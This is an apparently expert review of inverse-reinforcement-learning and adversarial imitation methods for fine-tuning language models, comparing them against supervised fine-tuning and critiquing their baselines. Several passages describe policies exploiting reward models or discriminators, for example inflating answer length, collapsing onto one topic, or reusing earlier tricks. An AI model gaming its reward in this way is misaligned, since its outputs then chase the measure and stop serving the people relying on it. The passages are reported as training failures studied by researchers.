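The overfitting is odd, given 285 million training examples. At the batch size of 16 that the researchers list for PaLM 2, a single pass would take almost 18 million updates. Their PaLM 2 runs lasted less than a week, so finishing one pass would have required about 30 updates a second. The model almost certainly saw only part of the data, so it can hardly have memorized sentence pairs through repetition. More likely, training pulled it towards the average quality and style of the training pairs, many of which come from the web,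 and away from the careful translations in the test set. PaLM 2 could already translate before fine-tuning, so this shift could make its translations worse.

If that is right, other ways of limiting the model's drift might work as well as IQLearn. A lower learning rate is the easiest to try, since both methods used the same rate. A KL penalty towards the starting model would limit the drift directly. The table includes neither of these, nor the entropy bonus from the T5 experiments, so the comparison with the most precise numbers has the weakest set of baselines.

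A further run with the discount γ set to zero would test the mechanism more directly. The squared term would no longer contain the value of the next state and would reduce to the square of the demonstrated token's logit, a penalty that still restrains the model but carries no information from later tokens. If this run also gained two BLEU points, the link between tokens would be unnecessary for the improvement, whereas no gain would make the case for IRL as the explanation much stronger.

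Overfitting is a less convincing explanation for IQLearn's advantage on TLDR and GSM8K, because the researchers saw no overfitting with PaLM 2 on those tasks and IQLearn still outperformed SFT at low temperature. But these results come from a single λ per task and an SFT baseline without a regularizer, and a model can benefit from regularization before its validation score visibly worsens. The experiments show that the penalty helps under these training settings, but not whether it helps because it is inverse reinforcement learning.

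### Whether the variety is useful later

Developers usually train a model further after SFT, so the practical value of a more varied model depends on the results of that training. Reinforcement learning needs varied samples because it learns from the differences between good and bad ones. Wulfmeier and colleagues give this as a reason to care about diversity, but they did not run that later training, and they acknowledge that Self-BLEU and entropy are little help in predicting its results. They also used no human raters, and RLHF would learn from such raters' choices between varied answers.

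They tested whether the reward that IQLearn learns could be useful later. In its online variant, the total reward for an answer had a rank correlation of 0.64 with ROUGE-1 on TLDR, 0.43 with BLEU on WMT22 and 0.17 with accuracy on GSM8K, while the SFT equivalents were all close to zero. This is encouraging for summaries and translations, but the correlation is weak on GSM8K, where the measure is the only one of the three that checks whether an answer is right. None of these figures comes from the offline method behind the main results.

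In later work on other fine-tuning methods, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, 2025) trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters with SFT and then with reinforcement learning against a verifier. In one series of Llama 3 models, accuracy after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in final accuracy. Extra epochs of SFT often raised the SFT score but reduced the gain from reinforcement learning. Loss on held-out examples and pass@k at a large *k* predicted final accuracy better than the SFT score did.

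Held-out loss and pass@k could both favor IQLearn. A penalty that reduces overfitting should lower held-out loss, and a model that produces more varied solutions may solve more problems when given many tries. But Self-BLEU, unlike pass@k, also improves when wrong solutions differ from each other. The T5 models could therefore have had much better Self-BLEU scores with no improvement in pass@k. Wulfmeier and colleagues measured Self-BLEU but not pass@k.

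Kang and colleagues also varied the data and the training schedule while keeping the SFT loss fixed. IQLearn changes the loss, and the evidence on doing that is less favourable. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on logic puzzles with a range of modified SFT losses, including some with a KL penalty and some that weighted tokens unequally, then gave every model identical reinforcement learning. Several of these losses beat plain SFT before reinforcement learning, but the lead often shrank or disappeared afterwards, and sometimes it reversed. For one model with 1.7 billion parameters, the loss that trained only on tokens the model already found likely gave the best score before reinforcement learning and the worst score after it. Even pass@k at large *k*, measured before reinforcement learning, did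 not always predict how the losses would rank afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues did not include IQLearn in their comparison of losses, and it might do better than the ones they tested. The usual argument for IQLearn is that a more varied starting model will learn more from reinforcement learning. A developer could test this prediction by giving the SFT and IQLearn checkpoints the same reinforcement learning and comparing the final models.

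## Learning a reward by contrasting demonstrations with the model's own answers

Contrast methods, unlike offline IQLearn, train partly on the model's own answers. This training is usually done in addition to ordinary SFT, but few published experiments test whether more SFT would have helped as much.

### From a hidden reward to a comparison of answers

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, start from the IRL problem in the first section, which is to find the reward whose best policy gives the demonstrations the highest probability. The problem is "bilevel" because it has one optimization inside another: each candidate reward has its own best policy. For a reward *r*, that policy is

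$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The constant Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it directly would mean scoring every possible answer to the prompt. However, log Z(x) equals the highest value that any policy can reach on average reward divided by β, minus the KL penalty. A developer can therefore estimate it by training a policy and scoring its answers. Substituting this into the original problem gives the minimax form

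$$\max_{r}\,\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)}{\beta}+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right],$$

where *y* is a demonstration and *ỹ* is the policy's own answer to the same prompt. Training the reward model widens the gap between the two scores, and training the policy narrows it.

Reward-learning fine-tuning (RFT) alternates between the two:

1. The language model answers prompts from the dataset.
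2. The reward model takes *K* training steps that raise the scores of the demonstrations and lower those of the model's answers.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to score well on the new reward without moving far from π_ref.
4. The cycle repeats, *T* times in all.

Li and colleagues ran the cycle only once in their experiments, training the reward model on the whole dataset and then training the policy. They never trained the reward model on the improved policy's answers, so any weakness in the reward model that the policy had learned to exploit went uncorrected.

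The implicit version, IRFT, has no separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for π_r gives r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z(x), and Z(x) cancels when one reward is subtracted from another for the same prompt. The language model's own probabilities can then stand in for the reward. Each pair of answers contributes the loss

$$\log\big(1+e^{-\Delta}\big),\qquad \Delta=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(\tilde y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tilde y\mid x)}.$$

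The model answers a set of prompts, trains on the resulting pairs for *K* steps, and then writes new answers. SPIN is the special case *T* = 1, where the model trains on one set of answers for the whole run. A second round of SPIN corresponds to *T* = 2 with the same *K*. IRFT extends SPIN by allowing the model to regenerate its answers more often.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, had derived SPIN differently, as a game in which the new model learns to tell human answers from those of its previous version. They chose the logistic loss because a linear loss has no lower limit, so training could keep reducing it indefinitely by lowering the score of the old answers.

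### What the model's own answers add

The IRL objective has a gradient that appears to contain more information than SFT's. With the fixed reference model left out, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(\tilde y\mid x)\big].$$

But the second term is exactly zero if *ỹ* comes from the current model. Probabilities sum to one, so any change that makes some answers more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount. Only the SFT gradient remains, so IRFT with fresh answers and this plain gradient would be SFT with added noise.

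The algorithm that Li and colleagues ran differs from SFT in two ways. First, after the first update, the model's own answers come from an older version of the model, and training lowers their probability. Second, the logistic loss gives each pair a weight of 1/(1 + e^Δ), so a pair counts for more when training has raised the probability of the model's own answer relative to that of the demonstration. At the first step, when the model still equals π_ref, every pair has a weight of one half, and the expected update is the same as SFT's at half the learning rate. Any advantage of IRFT or SPIN over SFT must therefore come from how they use negative examples. Li and colleagues prove that IRFT converges to a stationary point (where the gradient is zero), but acknowledge that it is unclear what policy this is.

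They also give a small example of how IRL might regularize. A prompt has three possible answers, the reference model gives them equal probability, and the only demonstration is the third answer. SFT moves all the probability to that answer. IRL with a reward between 0 and *R* gives it only e^(R/β)/(2 + e^(R/β)), or 79% when R/β = 2. Without the cap on the reward, IRL would also move all the probability to the third answer.

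Li and colleagues also used Anthropic-HH, a dataset of paired dialogue responses in which people marked the better one. They trained models only on the preferred responses, then compared the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses to new prompts. The SFT model gave the rejected responses higher probability, while RFT and IRFT favored the preferred ones. This suggests that what models learn by contrasting demonstrations with their own answers carries over to answers they never saw. However, the measure depends partly on length, since every extra token lowers a response's log-probability.

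### IRFT and SPIN on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Li and colleagues tested IRFT on Pythia-1.4b, a small pretrained model, and Zephyr-7b-sft-full, which had already gone through SFT on the dialogue dataset UltraChat. They used 50,000 demonstrations from the same dataset. The scores are averages over six tasks in Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which cover common sense, general knowledge, common falsehoods and grade-school maths.

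| Training | Times answers were generated | Total epochs | Pythia-1.4b | Zephyr-7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0 | 37.27 | 59.48 |
| SFT | – | 2 | 37.27 | not reported |
| SPIN, one round | 1 | 2 | 37.35 | 60.32 |
| IRFT | 5 | 2 | 37.36 | 60.71 |
| IRFT | 8 | 2 | 37.43 | 59.85 |
| SPIN, two rounds | 2 | 4 | 37.18 | 61.02 |
| IRFT | 10 | 4 | 37.69 | 61.03 |
| IRFT | 16 | 4 | 37.57 | 60.25 |

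On Zephyr, the best IRFT run beat two rounds of SPIN by 0.01 points after the same number of epochs, although it generated answers five times as often. The IRFT runs that regenerated answers most often did worse than SPIN at both training lengths. Li and colleagues suggest that frequent generation adds variance, and recommend five generations as a default. The tables list no seeds, so it is unclear whether the differences between IRFT settings would repeat.

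The gains on Pythia are too small to support a ranking. The model solved only 1% to 2% of the GSM8K problems, and its score of about 25% on MMLU, which has four options per question, is what guessing would produce. With two of the six task scores this close to zero or chance, the average can hardly change. The best IRFT run also trained for four epochs, while SFT trained for two. The six task scores for the run with 16 generations average 38.02, not the published 37.57, so either a task score or the average is wrong.

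Zephyr's gain of about 1.5 points is larger, but the Zephyr table has no run with further SFT. Li and colleagues say that more SFT would only harm this model, citing Chen and colleagues, who report that continued SFT on UltraChat left scores flat or lowered them. That makes the claim plausible, but testing it would require an SFT run with a tuned learning rate on the same 50,000 examples, scored by the same evaluation code.

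The evaluation code affects the scores. Chen and colleagues report that SPIN raised a Zephyr checkpoint from 58.14 to 63.16, with improvements of more than 10% on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods. Li and colleagues scored the same checkpoint at 59.48 before training and found a gain of 1.5 points after two rounds. The two starting scores differ by 1.3 points, almost as much as the whole gain in the later paper, so scores from the two papers can't be combined in one ranking.

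On GSM8K, the best IRFT run solved 34.34% of the 1,319 problems, 32 more than the starting model, which solved 31.92%. This gain of 2.4 points falls just short of the roughly 2.5 needed for statistical significance at this level of accuracy, even if the models are compared question by question. Two rounds of SPIN reached 35.56%, a large enough gain to be significant. The IRFT run with five generations scored 31.24%, slightly below the starting model.

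### RFT and the evaluator that chose its data

RFT has a real reward model, so it is a better test of whether learning a reward helps. Li and colleagues first trained Pythia-1.4b with SFT on all 160,000 preferred responses in Anthropic-HH. They then selected the 10,000 responses that a public reward model, beaver-7b-v3.0-reward, scored highest. From that checkpoint, they trained one model on these responses with SFT and another with RFT, using a one-billion-parameter network as the learned reward. The RFT model's answers scored higher on average than the SFT model's and won more of the direct comparisons.

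The SFT baseline is the right one, because it starts from the same checkpoint and uses the same 10,000 demonstrations. The evaluation is weaker, because beaver-7b rated the demonstrations and also scored the final answers and decided the comparisons. RFT's reward model learned to separate responses that beaver-7b rated highly from the model's ordinary answers. The easiest way to do this is to learn beaver-7b's preferences, including any unrelated to quality. Reinforcement learning can then push the model further towards those preferences than the demonstrations do, whereas SFT only copies the demonstrations. RFT could therefore win these comparisons even if human readers found its answers no better.

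The selection also brings in preference data indirectly. Beaver-7b is a reward model built to predict human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and the 10,000 demonstrations carry some of that information. Having people or a second, unrelated reward model score the same outputs would have been an easy check. Li and colleagues also claim that RFT tolerates low-quality demonstrations, but that claim needs separate evidence.

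### Rewards extracted from the SFT model

Other groups derive the reward from SFT itself. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, train a discriminator to tell the SFT model's answers from those of the model before SFT. They avoid using the demonstrations directly because GPT-4 wrote them, and a discriminator might learn to recognize GPT-4's verbs and formatting instead of good answers. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, skip the discriminator and compute the reward as

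$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where π₀ is the pretrained model. Li and colleagues, the Monash University group that linked SFT to IQLearn in *Beyond Imitation*, use the same kind of ratio for each token. In place of π₀ they put a checkpoint saved halfway through SFT.

These are close to being the same reward. A perfect discriminator trained on equal numbers of answers from the SFT model and the earlier model outputs exactly this log-ratio as its logit. The reward measures how much SFT raised the probability of an answer, so training on it moves the model further in the direction SFT had already taken. With a KL penalty of strength λ towards the SFT model, the best policy is proportional to

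$$\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

If SFT raised the probability of one of two possible answers from 50% to 60%, the formula with λ = 0.5 raises it further to 77%. The reward contains no information about the demonstrator beyond what SFT already put into the model. It may still help if SFT moved the model in the right direction but stopped too early, or if that direction is also right for prompts with no demonstrations. Two obvious controls are more SFT and extrapolating the logits without reinforcement learning.

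| Method | Use of the reward | Was further SFT a control? |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-RLignment | Picks the best of *N* sampled answers, with no further training | No. The SFT model gives one answer |
| *Beyond Imitation* | Reinforcement learning on the same prompts | No |
| Self-Rewarding PPO | Reinforcement learning on new prompts | Yes, with 6 epochs of SFT instead of 2 |

#### Choosing among sampled answers

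Sun and van der Schaar tested GPT-2 on avoiding harmful answers and Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on giving helpful ones. GPT-4 preferred the selected answer on 67.7% of the harmlessness prompts and the SFT model's answer on 17.6%. On the helpfulness prompts, the figures were 93.2% and 2.9%.

The most useful comparison is with a reward model trained on human preferences, which also chose among *N* answers. On helpfulness, this preference reward did about as well as the learned reward, beating SFT on 94.3% of prompts. Since two quite different rewards both beat SFT more than 90% of the time, the selection task may be easy. A control such as choosing the longest answer would have been useful. On harmlessness, the learned reward beat the preference reward by 42.2% to 22.7%, with ties on the rest. However, GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, which favors a reward derived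 from its own answers.

Sun and van der Schaar also compared training sets for the discriminator. According to public reward models, the discriminator selected better answers when its positive examples were the SFT model's answers rather than the demonstrations. Every version had negative examples, so their presence alone can't explain the best version's advantage, and what the discriminator learned from the contrast must also have mattered.

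They also included a negative-example baseline that applied DPO to demonstrations paired with the starting model's answers, much like one round of SPIN. It worked better on both tasks than DPO trained on the original preference pairs. But the training data differed, and the GPT-4 demonstrations may explain the better results.

#### A reward for every token

In *Beyond Imitation*, the Monash researchers trained four pretrained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations from the Open-Orca dataset. They then applied REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, on the same prompts. GPT-4o compared the results with the SFT model's answers on three sets of instructions, counting a tie as half a win. The new method won between 55.2% and 66.8% of the time, while SPIN won between 51.4% and 58.7%. The new method scored higher than SPIN in all 12 combinations of model and test set.

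Those results make it less likely that explicit negative examples are necessary, because this method never pairs a demonstration with a sampled answer. They don't show how much of the gain comes from the reward, since the SFT model had no further training. The reward is the difference between the halfway and final checkpoints, so continuing SFT for another half-run would have been a natural baseline. The researchers' model stayed ahead when they varied the temperature of both models on one of the test sets, which is evidence that sharper probabilities alone don't explain the gain.

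Subtracting the halfway checkpoint's log-probabilities is essential. With log π_SFT alone as the reward, the win rates fell to between 40.3% and 50.6%. Log-probabilities are never positive, so every extra token lowers the total and the model learns to stop early. The subtraction removes most of this bias.

The comparison with a sentence-level version is harder to interpret. That version uses the same reward but gives the total at the end of the answer. On AlpacaEval, one of the instruction sets, it scored 46.6% for Mistral-7B, against 61.0% for the token-level version. The Monash researchers attribute the gap to better credit assignment to individual tokens. Yet the two versions have the same expected gradient, apart from details such as clipping and the KL penalty, because a token cannot affect the reward for text that precedes it. Including that earlier reward adds only noise. A 14-point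 gap between methods with the same goal shows how much these results depend on stable optimization.

#### Reinforcement learning on new prompts

Zhang and colleagues tested this approach directly against longer SFT. They trained Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B on Tulu-v2, a mix of 326,000 instruction examples. They then ran proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on prompts from a different dataset, UltraFeedback. The results for Mistral were as follows.

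| Method | Instruction following (IFEval) | Maths (GSM8K) | AlpacaEval, raw win rate | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Average over four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 2 epochs | 42.45 | 46.47 | 4.60 | 8.95 | 29.96 |
| SFT, 6 epochs | 39.21 | 29.04 | 4.97 | 9.75 | 24.22 |
| SPIN | 45.08 | 42.99 | 4.29 | 5.81 | 28.29 |
| Self-Rewarding PPO | 47.60 | 46.93 | 13.23 | 12.47 | 32.43 |

Longer SFT did not produce the same gain and greatly lowered the maths score. Two epochs of SFT is therefore the fairer baseline, and Self-Rewarding PPO beat it by 2.5 points on average. More than half of that gain comes from AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers. The raw win rate rose by 8.6 points, but adjusting for length reduces the gain to 3.5, so longer answers probably account for part of it. The 0.46-point gain on GSM8K is well within sampling error.

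Length looks even more important in a second experiment, whose SFT data also included 9,000 GPT-4 answers to UltraFeedback prompts. For both models, Self-Rewarding PPO raised the raw AlpacaEval score but slightly lowered the length-adjusted one. Scores on IFEval, where a program checks whether the answer obeys the instructions, still improved, rising from 31.53 to 45.44 for LLaMA.

In the first experiment, LLaMA's IFEval score rose from 28.42 after SFT to 41.49 after Self-Rewarding PPO. The control, six epochs of SFT, achieved nearly half of that gain, reaching 34.77. PPO with a public reward model trained on preferences reached only 31.06. This suggests that the log-ratio was a better reward for this test, though not for every test. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, LLaMA's score with written reasoning fell from 25.67 after SFT to 18.30 after Self-Rewarding PPO. That contradicts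 the paper's claim that the method outperformed SFT on every benchmark.

Self-Rewarding PPO uses no explicit negative pairs, so any gain must come from the reward and the reinforcement learning, or from the UltraFeedback prompts, which longer SFT did not have. Running PPO on the Tulu-v2 prompts alone would show how much the UltraFeedback prompts contributed.

### A reward with eight named features

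Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, return to training a discriminator to tell demonstrations from the model's answers. Their method, PARED, limits the discriminator to eight numbers per answer. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, five describe the answer's topics, and one gives its length. A logistic regression on these features, their squares and their products supplies the reward, and a developer can inspect its weights. During reinforcement learning, the method repeatedly refits the weights to the model's latest answers.

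GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations for Anthropic-HH prompts, half for adults and half for children. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained model's answers with those of the original instruction-tuned model. It judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers excluded pairs where the order changed the verdict. The table shows the resulting win rates.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
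| SFT | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning on the two quality scores | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on the two quality scores, without SFT | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| PARED, without SFT | 72.1% | 51.7% |

PARED improved on SFT for both models, but neither model was also given further SFT as a control. On Qwen, PARED ran for 1,250 steps after SFT, with four sampled answers per prompt. DPO ran for 250 steps on demonstrations paired with saved model answers. This simple use of negative examples improved on SFT by 3.0 points, compared with 6.8 for PARED. The 95% intervals for DPO and PARED overlap slightly, so the extra benefit of the learned reward is uncertain. The Gemma comparison is less fair to DPO because the negative examples came from Qwen rather than Gemma.

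Some runs used only the average of the two quality scores, so their reward took nothing from the demonstrations. Without SFT, these runs matched PARED on Qwen and easily beat it on Gemma. After SFT, they also beat it on Gemma, by 14 points. Much of PARED's training signal may therefore come from the judgements of a 27-billion-parameter model, which SFT does not use. On Qwen after SFT, however, the quality scores alone made the model worse and PARED made it better. This is the best evidence that learning how to combine the features was useful.

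The discriminators were also better at recognizing demonstrations than at ranking a model's answers. In a separate test with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, they scored a random demonstration above a random model answer 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. When they chose the best of 16 answers, their choice beat a random alternative in only 58.2% of decided comparisons. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 answers were too alike for selection to help much.

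The named features did help reveal a fault. With the discriminator frozen after SFT, Qwen's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens because the learned weights rewarded length, and the win rate dropped to 58.1%. Continually refitting the discriminator kept answers near 648 tokens, but simply removing the length feature worked almost as well. Without that feature, the frozen reward reached 83.7% and the refitted one 84.6%.

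Closer imitation does not seem to explain PARED's gain after SFT. At the start of that stage, the discriminator could barely separate Qwen's answers from the demonstrations. By the last measurement, the distance between the two sets of features had roughly tripled, even though the judge preferred the new answers. The answers also grew from an average of 553 tokens to 648, moving further from the demonstrations' average of 532. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have rewarded length or style, and that their intervals leave out variation between training runs.

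## Adversarial training on reasoning tasks

Adversarial imitation is hard to run on language models even when the task needs no reasoning. Wulfmeier and colleagues needed both an SFT checkpoint and an added SFT loss to make GAIL work on T5. On PaLM 2, they found GAIL "highly challenging to stabilize".

The starting checkpoint matters because a discriminator that can identify every answer as the model's will give them all about the same low score, so the model can't learn which ones came closest to the demonstrations. If the discriminator is too weak, the model learns to exploit its mistakes. When PARED ran with a frozen discriminator, for example, Qwen's answers grew to more than twice their original length. Wulfmeier's fixes also make GAIL's results harder to interpret, because the model starts from SFT and keeps training on the SFT loss, so part of its score comes from SFT.

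Since 2025, three groups have used adversarial training on problems that take several steps to solve, and all three report large gains over SFT. However, two of the groups trained models that both learned from an inferred reward and wrote out their reasoning before answering, while the SFT models did neither.

### The training loop

The three systems are R-AIRL, from Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*; RARO, from Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*; and RAL, from Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*. All three repeat the same steps:

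1. The model samples 8 or 16 responses to a prompt, each with some reasoning followed by an answer.
2. The discriminator scores each response by how much it resembles a demonstration.
3. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's score. It then makes every token in the above-average responses more likely, including the reasoning, and every token in the others less likely.
4. The discriminator trains on demonstrations and the model's recent responses.

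This loop can teach a model to reason even when the demonstrations contain only answers. For a model that writes reasoning *z* before its answer *y*, the probability of the answer is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z).$$

Maximizing the likelihood of the answer directly would require summing its probability over every possible reasoning trace *z*. Supervised fine-tuning on answers alone avoids the sum by leaving *z* out, which produces a model that answers without reasoning first. The adversarial loop samples a few traces and reinforces those that led to answers the discriminator scored highly.

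| | R-AIRL | RARO | RAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations contain | Reasoning and answers | Answers | Answers |
| Discriminator examines | Tokens of the reasoning and answer | The model's answer beside the demonstration | One answer at a time |
| Discriminator model | Separate copy of the base model | The trained model itself | Separate, up to 235 billion parameters |
| Size of trained models | 3 to 8 billion | 1.5 to 7 billion | 0.6 to 32 billion |
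| SFT baseline reasons before answering | Yes | No | No |

### What kept training stable

RARO's main change is to show the discriminator two answers, one from the model and one from the demonstration, and allow it to call a tie. A discriminator that sees only one answer has to guess when the model is very good, which adds noise to the reward. In RARO's maths runs, the discriminator gets a reward of 1 for picking out the demonstration and 0.55 for a tie, so a tie has the higher expected reward when its confidence is below 55%. The model gets 1 if the discriminator picks its answer as the demonstration and 0.6 for a tie.

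Cai and colleagues tested RARO on maths problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the method's components one at a time. The full method scored 41.3%, with a standard error of 1.9 points.

| Component removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Separate models instead of a shared one | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| One answer at a time instead of a pair | 36.9% |
| Discriminator gives its verdict without reasoning | 35.9% |
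| No replay of earlier answers | 35.4% |

SFT scored 35.7% on the same test, so removing either of the last two components eliminated RARO's advantage. Without its own reasoning, the discriminator labeled every comparison a tie. Without the replay buffer, which supplies half of its training examples from the model's earlier answers, the discriminator lost its ability to detect tricks the model had used before, and the model cycled back to them. The discriminator's reward began to fluctuate widely after about 300 steps, and the discriminator again ended up labeling comparisons as ties.

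R-AIRL also uses a replay buffer. Its discriminator trains for 250 steps before the model starts learning, then gets three updates per model update. Fanconi and colleagues also limited the size of the reward, but accuracy ranged only from 52% to 58% across six settings of that limit, and it was as high with no limit as with any.

How often R-AIRL's discriminator gave a score mattered far more. With "sparse" rewards, it scores only the last token and applies that score to the whole response, while with "dense" rewards it scores every token. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, solved 85.8% of GSM8K problems with sparse rewards and 38.4% with dense ones. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the gap to misclassified tokens, which add noise to the reward. In some dense runs, the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not.

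R-AIRL gives the discriminator extra updates, whereas RAL skips discriminator updates while the discriminator's recent accuracy is above a threshold of 75% or 90%, so that the model can catch up. RAL also penalizes drift from the starting model and uses the discriminator's probability directly as the reward, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. For their hardest task, Bou and colleagues added a replay buffer and computed rewards with a slowly updated copy of the discriminator, but performance still rose and fell during training.

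Bou and colleagues also tested a discriminator that did not train. They asked an 8-billion-parameter model to write research abstracts, without telling it that the reference abstracts were all biomedical. The frozen discriminator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which was given a real abstract for comparison and a hint about the field. The model's reward rose steadily, but 125 of its last 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. With a discriminator that kept training, the model moved to biomedical topics and its abstracts stayed varied. The two discriminators also differed in other ways, including how they scored answers.

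### R-AIRL against SFT on the same reasoning

R-AIRL has the fairest SFT baseline of the three because both models were trained on demonstrations with reasoning and generated reasoning at test time. The tasks were GSM8K, medical exam questions from MedReason, and MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions from many fields with up to ten options each. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly in a single attempt. The last column shows results for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a verifier checks the final answer.

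| Task | Model | SFT | R-AIRL, sparse | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| MedReason | Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
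| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

Fanconi and colleagues report that R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of nine settings when they took the best reward version for each. The sparse version alone also beat SFT in seven. But the four wins outside GSM8K were between 0.4 and 1.7 points, and their 95% intervals overlap with SFT's. With Llama on MMLU-Pro, R-AIRL fell short of SFT by more than any of these four margins.

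The GSM8K gains of about 14 to 16 points are too big to be chance. One likely reason is a weak SFT baseline. People wrote the GSM8K demonstrations, while language models generated those for the other two tasks. Training on short human solutions may have moved these instruction-tuned models away from a solution style that worked better for them, which reinforcement learning would have preserved. The comparison has no scores for the models before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether SFT made them worse.

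R-AIRL also checks whether each sampled response reaches the same answer as the demonstration, rather than only contrasting demonstrations with samples. The discriminator learns to treat responses with matching answers as good examples and the rest as bad ones. Fanconi and colleagues added this check to stop the discriminator from just learning the demonstrator's style. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, it raised accuracy from 31% to 56%.

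When the demonstrations are correct, checking whether a model's answer matches the demonstrated one is nearly the same as checking whether it is right. A developer with such demonstrations could use agreement as the reward and skip the discriminator. RLVR is close to that simpler method, and it scored higher than R-AIRL in all nine settings. R-AIRL's results are decent evidence that reinforcement learning can beat copying demonstrations on GSM8K, but they give little reason to infer a reward for tasks with a single correct answer.

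The discriminator also trains on demonstrations with deliberately inserted mistakes. In the same 3-billion-parameter experiment, adding mistakes with swapped arithmetic symbols improved the reward, raising the gain from using it to choose among sampled answers from 8 points to 18. The model itself did not improve, and the accuracy of a single answer stayed at 56%.

Fanconi and colleagues also report that the learned reward locates a mistake to within seven tokens up to 86.1% of the time. Chance would give about 56% in that setting, because the discriminator scored blocks of 15 tokens. The test mistakes were changed numbers and swapped operators, much like those the discriminator had trained on, so the result may not hold for errors that models make on their own.

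Qwen3-4B scored below 5% on the much harder AIME competition problems with both SFT and R-AIRL. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the largest gain, 1.2 points, is about a third of a problem.

### RARO against SFT on answers alone

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks, using Qwen2.5 models that had no special training in reasoning. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 wrote the demonstrations. DeepMath is a collection of about 103,000 maths problems with worked solutions, but Cai and colleagues discarded the solutions because RARO can't use them. For poetry, the demonstrations were about 40,000 published poems, with prompts that GPT-5 wrote to fit them. GPT-5 also judged how often each model's poems were better than the originals.

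Besides SFT, the baselines included two ways of training a model to reason without a discriminator. In "rationalization", the starting model writes an explanation for each demonstration and is then trained on both by SFT. In RL-Logit, the model writes its own reasoning and receives a reward based on how probable that reasoning makes the demonstrated answer. Another baseline was an iterative form of DPO that, like SPIN, trains the model to prefer demonstrations to its own answers.

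| Method | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 3B | DeepMath, 7B | Poetry wins, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.0 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| SFT | 40.7 | 35.7 | 39.0 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Rationalization | 12.5 | 34.5 | 32.3 | 48.6 | 5.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 40.4 | 33.0 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| RL-Logit | 2.2 | 37.7 | 43.1 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 41.3 | 49.1 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
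| RLVR | 57.7 | 50.9 | 55.8 | 66.2 | – |

RARO beat every method that did not use a verifier, but its lead over SFT does not measure how well it inferred the reward, because the SFT model had learned to answer without reasoning first. All methods had a nominal limit of 2,048 reasoning tokens, but SFT scored exactly 40.7% on Countdown whether the limit was 256 tokens or 4,096. RARO scored lower than SFT with 256 tokens (33.1%), about the same with 512 (40.9%), and higher with 1,024 (51.2%) and 4,096 (61.3%).

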